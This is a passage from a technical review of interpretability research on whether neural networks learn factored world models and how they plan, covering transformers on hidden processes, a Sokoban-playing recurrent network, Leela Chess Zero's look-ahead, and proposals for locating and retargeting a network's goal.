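Here b₁ ⊗ b₂ is the joint belief, which lists the product of each entry of b₁ with each entry of b₂. The formula leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A joint belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs stays a product after any number of tokens. The parts can still influence each other. If the blue crate tends to follow the red one, the beliefs stay separate as long as blue responds only to what the tokens reveal about red.

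Now suppose a faulty cable replaces half of the codes with random ones. After code A, the observer should give each crate a 70% chance of being on the left. The chance that both are on the left is 53%, higher than the 49% that comes from multiplying the two chances as if they were independent. If the observer then learned that red was on the right, code A was probably random, and the chance that blue is on the left would fall from 70% to 57%. The noise has linked the two beliefs, and an observer that stores them separately loses that link.

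### Five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Three each emit one of three symbols at each step, and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination of five symbols has its own token, for a total of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The transformers received only the token numbers, with no sign that each number stood for a combination.

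The belief about each of the five processes takes two numbers to describe, so the factored form needs 10 dimensions. The joint form needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. To find out which form the network used, Shai and colleagues counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. By this measure, the factored form needs 10 directions and the joint form needs 135. The network's count was about 100 before training and fell to 11 during training. A network with 480 units per layer, wide enough to hold the joint form, also learned the factored form.

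The researchers then varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. Counted separately, the five processes used a total of 14 dimensions, while the activations for all five together filled 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. This division was already present in the network's first step, which converts each token number into a list of activations. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the outputs of those before it, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

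How a transformer produces predictions may encourage factoring. Its last step adds up a score for each token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When five processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, one for each process. The network can therefore get the right answer by adding five separate scores, without combining its beliefs about the processes.

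Adding noise to the data provides a harder test, because factoring then makes predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the network's representation first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It hardly expanded afterward at noise levels up to 5%. At higher levels it did expand as further training improved the predictions, but even at 50% it ended up closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

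Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. A more modest explanation is that any learner that makes the largest improvements first would learn the separate beliefs before the link between them. In the warehouse, the separate beliefs already capture most of what the code reveals, giving a 49% chance where the correct figure is 53%. Both explanations suggest that a network with limited training or limited capacity would keep the parts and drop weak connections between them.

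Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory, gave weaker results. A simple one with 32 units per layer needed 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units needed about 16. The LSTM, a more elaborate type, showed a similar increase with only 32 units. All of them were still much closer to the factored form than to the joint one. The difference could matter for planning, because some of the most closely studied trained agents, including networks that play Sokoban, are recurrent.

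### Finding the parts of a process

The researchers in these experiments knew the parts because they had put them there. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how to find the parts when a process is given as a single whole. Its building block is the transducer, a device with a memory that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. When one transducer feeds another, the pair acts like a single transducer with one memory state for every combination of the two transducers' states.

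Their example is a solar-powered rover on Mars. One module tracks the rover's position, another the weather, and a third the battery, whose charge depends on both the motors and the sunlight.

To split the whole into parts, Boyd and colleagues define a score, intransducibility, for any proposed module. It measures how much the past still helps predict the module's future once its present memory and all its inputs from then on are known. The score is zero exactly when the module is valid. For instance, if the battery module kept no record of the charge, knowing that the rover had driven hard for an hour would help predict the next voltage reading, so the score would be above zero.

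Boyd and colleagues compare the score to the remainder in division. Their procedure splits off the smallest valid module and repeats this with what is left until it reaches "prime" modules that it can't split further. Unlike a whole number, which has only one set of prime factors, a process may divide into modules in several ways.

The same world can be factored in more than one way, which complicates the search for parts inside a network. Suppose a red crate and a blue crate sit on an endless row of squares. A program could track their two positions, or it could track their midpoint and the gap between them. Moving the red crate one square east always shifts the midpoint by half a square and changes the gap by one, so the program can update each quantity without knowing the other. Both models are factored, but a researcher who expected one subspace per crate might not recognise the second.

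### Parts that respond to each other

Boyd and colleagues' theory covers only one-way influence. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends it to parts that respond to each other. The paper calls these parts agents, but each is a simple automaton that receives a message, updates its memory and sends a message back. A transformer observes the exchange from outside and learns to predict it.

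Ehrlich and colleagues proved that the observer's beliefs about two such agents stay separate if they start separate and the observer sees every message, because the agents influence each other only through messages. They also proved that any pair of data streams can be described as an exchange between two agents. Such a description is useful only if the agents are simple, since otherwise their memories could be so large that factoring would simplify little.

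In the main experiment, a linear probe on the trained network explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct belief about each agent. The network had kept track of memories it was never shown, as the warehouse observer would.

To test whether the network used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of its activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. They then compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal observer whose belief had changed in the same way. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the ideal observer. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. The network's predictions therefore depend on a belief that researchers can change for one agent at a time, though the method didn't work well for every process they tried.

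The savings grow quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, each agent passes messages to the next, and the belief about each agent takes 8 numbers. With five agents, the factored form has 40 dimensions and the joint form has 59,048. Ehrlich and colleagues again counted the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation. The joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions for three, four and five agents. In each case, the count for the trained networks was within one of the much smaller number needed for the factored beliefs.

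Hiding some of the messages can remove the advantage. Someone who hears one side of a telephone call has to guess what the other person said, so their guess about one speaker's mood depends on their guess about the other's. In one process that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, an ideal observer needs 8 dimensions if it sees both agents' messages and about 22 if it sees only one agent's. Trained networks used 16 on average when they saw all the messages and 27 when half were hidden. The number rose in all ten comparisons, though even the networks that saw everything used twice as many dimensions as necessary. Outside the laboratory, much of the interaction between parts goes unrecorded, so the conditions for lossless factoring will often not hold.

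### Correct outputs from disorganised networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They argue that ordinary training tends to split knowledge that belongs together into disconnected pieces, so that a network might count apples by one mechanism and bricks by another. It also tends to mix abilities that should be independent, so that changing one disturbs the other. They call the ideal alternative a "unified factored representation", where "unified" means that the network has one mechanism for each ability, not that it treats the whole situation jointly.

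Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and outputting its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked from a set of 15, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with an equivalent layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two pictures look identical.

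The networks are very different inside. Each unit's activity across all the pixels forms an image, so researchers can see how the picture takes shape. The skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network but only at the output of the trained one. The bred network also has separate units that correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

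Kumar and colleagues also looked for order in combinations of units, since the trained network might be just as orderly there as the bred one. They checked other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still changed in sensible ways.

A bigger problem is that the skull task may not resemble other tasks. The network was trained on the correct colour of every pixel and never had to draw anything else, so it gained nothing by learning that skulls are symmetric. A network that predicts many different sequences has more to gain by reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy setting and don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect.

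The paper also gives examples from language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Such errors are harder to find in later models, but correct answers alone would not prove that the fractures have gone, as the skull example shows.

The hypothesis does not directly contradict the results of Shai and colleagues, because Shai and colleagues measured how a network stores its beliefs, while Kumar and colleagues are mostly concerned with the mechanisms that compute its output. A crane network could have a factored stored state, with a separate subspace for each crate's position, even if its transition model used one mechanism to move the red crate in the left half of the floor and another in the right half.

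### A street map with impossible streets

When a network is trained on taxi routes, researchers can check its model of the world against a real map. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always chose legal turns, but the maps the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

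Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the test with longer training on 91 million random routes. An ordinary transformer now predicted a legal next turn every time. But after two routes that ended at the same junction and had the same destination, it continued in the same way in only 65% of cases, whereas a model that had learned the map properly would always do so. When the researchers forced it to take frequent detours, 15% of its routes became invalid.

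Teoh and colleagues' explanation is that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to summarise the past in a single consistent state. They added a second training task, in which the network's internal state and the next token had to be enough to predict its next internal state. They proved that perfect success at both tasks would turn the internal state into a belief state. In practice the improvement was partial. The network gave matching continuations in 71% of cases, and the share of invalid routes after detours fell to 5%. Its internal states also became more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 instead of 160.

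However, compactness did not guarantee a consistent map. Another network, trained to predict several tokens ahead, had an effective dimension of 58 but gave matching continuations in only 64% of cases.

The contrast with the five hidden processes probably has to do with how much information a network needs to predict the next token. In the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the belief about each part and the probabilities of its next symbol determine each other, so a network can't predict the next token perfectly without holding all the information in the belief. In Manhattan, two distant junctions may allow exactly the same turns, so a network can confuse them and still always choose a legal turn. Training on next-token prediction therefore puts much less pressure on the network to tell them apart.

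The taxi results show that a network's model can be inconsistent, but they don't show whether it is factored or joint, because a taxi's state is a single location, as in the maze experiments with people. Testing for factoring would require a world with several things to track.

### What the policy of a capable agent guarantees

A firmer guarantee comes from the theorem of Richens and colleagues that the policy of an agent with enough multi-step goals determines an approximate transition function. The error in the recovered probability of a transition is at most

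√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.5 means that the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would. For a transition with even odds and sequences of 51 sub-goals, such a failure rate raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.14. Longer sequences reduce it further, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But if a transition happens only once in a hundred times, the limit for the perfect agent is 0.02, twice the probability itself. Such an agent may have learned nothing about rare events.

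The either-or goals reveal the model through a series of bets on how often an action will succeed. Suppose the crane sometimes slips when it tries to move the red crate east. The agent is to make 50 attempts, and its first action commits it to one of two ways to meet its goal, having at most k attempts succeed or having more than k succeed. If a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises to 35, a move must succeed about 70% of the time.

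Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

The method recovers a model from the agent's policy alone, so two crane programs with the same policy would yield the same model, whether their own models were joint or factored. The two skull networks are a real example of identical behaviour with different internals. Examining the recovered model for separate parts would not help either, because that model approximates the true behaviour of the environment. If the crates move independently, the recovered model will divide by crate whatever the agent's own model looks like. Richens and colleagues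 also point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan.

An agent may not even depend on the component that its designers call the world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a system that learns to predict its own future latent vectors without any reward. The tasks were simple, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The researchers ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with the latent vectors that the system computed from what really happened. A perfect match scored 100%.

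| System on the cart-and-pole task | Input | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact positions and velocities | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One camera image and exact velocities | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM | Exact positions and velocities | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | Three camera images and exact velocities | 96% | 178 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with a model whose predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for the poor model. By contrast, LeWM's predictions from images were good for 30 steps, but swinging up the pole requires a longer plan.

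These results are compatible with the theorem, because each agent learned a single task and the theorem concerns agents with many multi-step goals. It also concerns information in the policy as a whole, which need not be in any particular component. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all such systems fail. Still, a researcher who looked for TD-MPC2's plans only in its world model could be studying a part that has little influence on the agent's behavior.

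### From predicting sequences to planning

The clearest evidence for unprompted factoring comes from networks that never choose an action. In the experiments of Ehrlich and colleagues, the transformer receives data that includes agents but does not act itself. A planner also has to compare the outcomes of actions it has not taken, and it could do this by searching over whole states even if it had a separate belief about each crate.

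A network trained to predict tokens has to account for everything that affects them, but one trained on reward can ignore whatever makes no difference to its score. If the crane lost a point whenever the three crates were not all in the same row, its network might store the differences between their rows but not their columns. Its internal parts would then correspond more closely to the goal than to the objects.

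The main reason to expect factoring in larger systems is the number of states they would otherwise have to represent. Twenty crates on a floor of 100 squares have 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements, far more than any network could store separately. Shai and colleagues argue that models trained on massive datasets therefore face extreme pressure to factor. The argument rules out a complete joint representation, but a network could also save space by learning a collection of rules that work in the situations it usually meets. Studies of how large language models track the people and objects in a text offer evidence about which happens in practice, but tracking objects is not the same as planning for them. To learn whether planning also divides by object, researchers have to examine networks that learned to act in a world where several objects can get in each other's way.

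## Do trained agents plan over whole states?

Researchers have learned most about planning in trained agents from a network that plays Sokoban, where boxes easily get in each other's way. The network learned to plan even though its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. It works out routes for all the boxes on one map of the board, extending many short route segments at once, and researchers have found no tree of complete future boards inside it. Its architecture favours this method, so other kinds of agent may plan differently.

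### A network that learned to push boxes

A Sokoban level in these studies has a playing area of 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and can't pull boxes or push two at once. The network gains 10 points for solving the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. If all 64 squares were open floor, the boxes could be placed in 635,376 ways, each leaving 60 squares for the player, for a total of about 38 million states. Walls reduce this number.

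The network uses a 2019 design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a number, the network combines the numbers in the 3-by-3 patch around it, using a small table of weights called a kernel. It applies the same kernel at every square, which is called convolution. The network is also recurrent, meaning it carries its channels' values forward from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move.

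Training is model-free, meaning here that the network learns only from rewards and has no separate component for predicting the next board. Its behaviour nevertheless suggested planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that its solve rate rose by 4.7% when researchers showed it the first board ten times before letting it move. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that it often paces in circles before it starts pushing, mostly at the beginning of a level. They believe it learned to do this to gain time for computation. But a network could benefit from extra time without having a plan, so the researchers had to look inside the network.

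### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction in which the next box to leave it would move, and the direction from which the player would next enter it. Each could be any of the four directions or "never".

They trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer held for the square, so they had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, which means that the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. Giving the probes the surrounding 3-by-3 patch barely helped, so the plan for a square is mostly stored at that square.

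When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In one level, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to use for a box. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves steadily improved, so the network was using the extra time to refine its plan.

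Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether it controls behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 with the same choice of routes for one box. Without edits, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the square where the long route began, they added the direction for that route's first move. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

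Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. Edits to the box's route succeeded in 56% of attempts in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. When the edits changed one box's route, the network could still deliver the other three, but this is a weak test of whether the routes are independent because those three boxes started right next to targets.

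The evidence that routes grow from both ends was weaker because it came from inspecting examples. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained network and the research question, but not the answers. The agents rediscovered 76% of the findings on average, but they missed the planning from both ends.

### Channels that mark a route

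Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps, and found they could read its plan without probes. They went through all 96 channels by hand and worked out what most of them mark. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. If a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right, the "push down" channels are active on the first two squares of its route and the "push right" channels on the next two.

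The researchers call 59 of the channels path channels. Of these, 20 mark the boxes' routes, 10 mark the player's route, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for the next action and for target locations, as well as 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

To check the division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current board, so it lost only their memory. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

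The researchers also tried to make the network take a different action by changing the channels according to their labels. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-route channels | 86.3% |
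| Player-route channels | 53.2% |
| Activations along a probe's direction for box routes | 82.5% |
| Activations along a probe's direction for player routes | 20.7% |

The player-route channels scored lower partly because they affect the action only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included box pushes. They still worked much better than the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so changing activations along a probe's direction partly changed the wrong channels.

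### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is in identifiable channels, the researchers could trace how the network builds it by examining the kernels that connect those channels. Kernels that respond to the image of the board start the process by activating path channels on a few squares next to boxes, the player and targets.

Other kernels then extend these beginnings. If the "push right" channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right. A backward kernel extends a route from the target towards the box. Suppose a box needs six pushes along a straight corridor. A route that grows by one square per update from one end takes six updates to complete, but one that grows from both ends takes three. Because these kernels encode where a push takes a box, Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a learned transition model.

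A third set of kernels lets a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones for straight lines, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls, targets and nearby boxes contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from growing into places where a box cannot go.

The same negative numbers let the network abandon a bad route. In one test level, a route grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue upward or turn. The upward branch was stronger, but it ran into a wall. The wall produced a strongly negative number, which the extension kernels carried back along the route to the junction. This weakened the upward branch until the other branch became stronger and reached the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through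 the wall.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative number positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for channels that hold plans for the distant future, and in 49% for channels that hold plans for the next few moves. Negative numbers also have other purposes in the short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

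If two routes for a box remain possible, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. In a level with two equally good routes, only one stayed active after about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

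Understanding these kernels let Taufeeque and colleagues get the network to solve a larger board. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. On a 40-by-40 board, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the channels by 1.2, with no further training, the routes stayed active over longer distances and the network solved the level. The result is sensitive to this factor. The paper's main text gives it as 1.4, but the appendix reports that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4. The researchers also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only boards of the original size, with a simple probe that picks the next action.

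### One map for four boxes

Suppose each of four boxes has two possible routes. A whole-state search would have to distinguish all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The Sokoban network needs to represent only the eight individual routes, which can grow and compete on the same map.

But the network's plan is factored by place, so it isn't the per-object planning described for the crane either. None of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe belongs to a particular box. The same "push right" channels serve all four boxes, and they record what will happen to whichever box is on a square. The crane program would be similar if, instead of having separate plans for red, blue and green, it covered its floor with arrows showing which way to move any crate that stood there.

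A map of arrows has a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 to 50. Suppose one box will soon go right from a square, and another will later go down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while the second box's push is stored in the long-term "down" channel. This suppression operates only among short-term channels, so it doesn't erase the later push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

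So the network handles one kind of coupling, competition for a square, by adding a second copy of part of the map. This takes much less capacity than representing every combination of box positions. Whether it's enough depends on how often boxes interact in more complicated ways. The order of pushes can matter a great deal in Sokoban, as it did for the crates in a dead-end corridor, but the map records order only through its division into short and long term.

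Something in the network coordinates the boxes, since the network solves levels where this matters and sometimes reassigns boxes to different targets. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but their account doesn't cover when or why it switches. Small changes to a level, such as moving the player by one square, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. This coordination is therefore the least understood part of the network, and any reasoning about the whole board would most likely happen there.

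### What the map values

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels also work like a value function. Targets raise the activation of routes that lead to them, obstacles lower the activation of routes they block, and the contest selects the direction with the highest activation. On this view, the activation for "push right" at a square roughly estimates how good that push would be.

The estimate leaves out part of the training reward, the 0.1-point penalty for each step. A correct value function would give a long route a lower value than a short one to the same target, but the path channels don't seem to do this. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because routes grow at a limited speed and a short one tends to connect its box to a target first. That route then suppresses the others.

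To separate the effect of a route's length from how soon it reached the target, the researchers set up a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route from the same box to the same target. When they started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-step route, which scores 0.6 points lower. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The choice depended on which route reached the target first or with the most activation.

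The test used a single constructed level, and the researchers had to put the half-finished routes into the network by hand. It also covered only the path channels. The network has a separate output trained to predict total future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this output accounts for route length by counting the active squares. The network still favors short routes, but this preference comes from how the planning process works rather than from a number in the map.

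They then call the network a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Their conference slides are more cautious about one part of this, referring to "sort of a value function". The description is reasonable if a contest between partial routes counts as search. It fits less well if search means scoring complete plans by a consistent standard, because the contest has built-in biases. For example, "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right", so it tends to win ties.

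### How much comes from the architecture

Even before training, a DRC network has a separate set of numbers for every square, and its kernels reach only neighbouring squares and work the same way everywhere. It could hardly avoid storing some information by place, and it can easily learn to grow routes one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. This shows the result is reliable for DRC, but all five networks share the same architecture, so it may not hold for other architectures.

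Sokoban itself is another possible cause. A push affects only the player, one box and the squares next to them, so local planning might be efficient even for a learner with no built-in grid. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study the same game in a network without built-in locality.

The other Sokoban networks examined so far only partly meet this condition. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which is convolutional but not recurrent. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent convolutional networks with different numbers of layers. In one comparison, they used Bush and colleagues' probes to measure how complete each network's plan of the player's route was. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few steps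 and performed almost equally well. Building a plan gradually over several moves therefore doesn't depend on DRC's depth, though both networks still had a grid inside.

A transformer comes closer, because attention lets any position take in information from any other. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly until its choice of action settles. It solved about twice as many Sokoban levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. With each repetition, the best future pushes became easier for probes to read from its activations, and in levels it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. This looks like the gradual planning in DRC. But each repetition begins with a convolution, and the probes show only that information about future pushes builds up, not whether the network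 plans with local pieces or complete boards.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer agent can learn to search even if its only reward comes at the end. The agent searches by interacting with its environment, so the result does not show what a plan inside such an agent would look like.

Evidence from another puzzle suggests that a network's parts can follow the rules of a task instead of its layout. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on records of Sudoku puzzles being solved. The network organised its information by row, column and 3-by-3 block, the groups in which each digit may appear only once, rather than cell by cell, which is the obvious way to factor the grid. In its last layer, certain units each detected when one particular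 cell had only one possible digit left. This network learned from worked solutions, and Sudoku has no moving objects, so the result is only weak evidence about planning.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a useful comparison because its parts are strongly coupled. A move that is good for one piece can be a serious mistake if it leaves another undefended, and the opponent's replies link all the pieces. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine also runs a tree search, but they switched this off, leaving a 15-layer transformer that processes the board once and outputs a probability for each move.

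The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied the network's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Only three squares had much effect: the changed square, the square where the immediate move would end, and the square where the player's following move would end. Copying activations for that last square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

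A probe could also identify that next move, two turns ahead counting the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the destination of the later move to the destination of the immediate one. In over 10% of puzzles, the effect of removing that connection was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

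These experiments followed only one line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal continuations. Disrupting the square of the later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to start the other. The component that carries information back from later moves seemed to handle the two lines separately. Cruz also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence. He cautions that the results don't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

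Neither study found complete future boards. The network seems to store a future move at the square where the piece will land, even though it learned from the results of an earlier engine's tree search, which compared whole board positions. It reproduces many of that search's results, with no sign that it copied the search tree. But the architecture makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion here too, because the transformer has one sequence position for each of the 64 squares. Its last step also scores each possible move using only the activations at the squares where that move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network would store future moves on their squares too. A complete future board could also be spread across all 64 sequence positions in a form that these tests would miss.

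Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, including the future moves and the connection that carries information back from them. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the last layers tended to replace it with a quieter move.

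When Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The network's separate estimate of who would win had favoured the correct move in 97% of them, so it had chosen moves that its own evaluation rated as worse. The search that supplied the training targets would have put about 93% of its weight on the correct move, so a fault in the training objective doesn't explain this. The network appears to have one process that looks ahead and another that favours safe play, and the second can override the first. This is a form of arbitration between two ways of choosing a move, not between plans for different pieces.

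### Foraging without a built-in map

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a world of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agents see only the nearest 9 by 11. The agents have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Their reward has separate terms for health, food, drink and energy. A recurrent network with 512 units handles each agent's memory and decisions. It has no grid layout and no separate world model.

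After exploring a new world, the agents went back to places where they had found food. A statistical model of their choices gave each place a score by adding up its features. The agents tended to prefer places they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and to avoid places where they had met predators. We would expect these choices from an agent that evaluates each place separately and goes to the best one. But an additive model can also fit the choices of an agent that compares whole routes, and the researchers did not test the two possibilities against each other.

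Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an agent's future position, and did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They interpret this as evidence of planning. It is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, partly because these agents were also trained to report their own position. Agents trained on reward alone did not develop a readable map of their position, and the probes predicted their future positions no better than chance. These agents also performed worse in large worlds, though not in small ones.

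The researchers did not report changing the predicted positions to see whether the agents went somewhere else. An agent's current position and habits could also reveal much about where it will be 50 steps later, even if it has no plan. To test whether these agents plan for each place separately, one could alter their memory of one food source and check whether their estimates for the others stay the same.

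## How do researchers look for a goal inside a network?

Studies of Sokoban and chess networks have taught researchers a good deal about how a network builds a plan, but much less about how to identify the plan's goal. Some proposed methods for identifying it assume that the network stores its goal in one place, where a researcher could read and replace it. Others assume only that information about the goal must be somewhere between what the agent perceives and what it does. Behavioural methods ignore the network's internals. In small agents, researchers have redirected some behaviour, but they have not found a place where they can insert any goal they choose.

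### Replacing the goal of a search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". With good enough tools, a researcher would find the part of an AI system that searches for plans and the system's own concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and then connect the two. The system would then plan for that target, whatever goal its training had given it.

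The strategy works only if the system has such a concept and has learned a general-purpose search. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), defines this as a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan. A crane program would have one if its planner took the positions of the bays as an input, but not if it looked up good actions in a table made for one set of bays.

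Wentworth expects trained systems to have general-purpose search partly because planners solve problems in pieces. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for one to Sacramento, and it can use the same search for both if the search accepts any destination. One reusable search also takes up less of a network than many specialised ones, and Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions. Shortcuts that guide the search often depend more on the environment than on the goal. For almost any destination, for example, it helps to prefer roads that reduce the straight-line distance to it.

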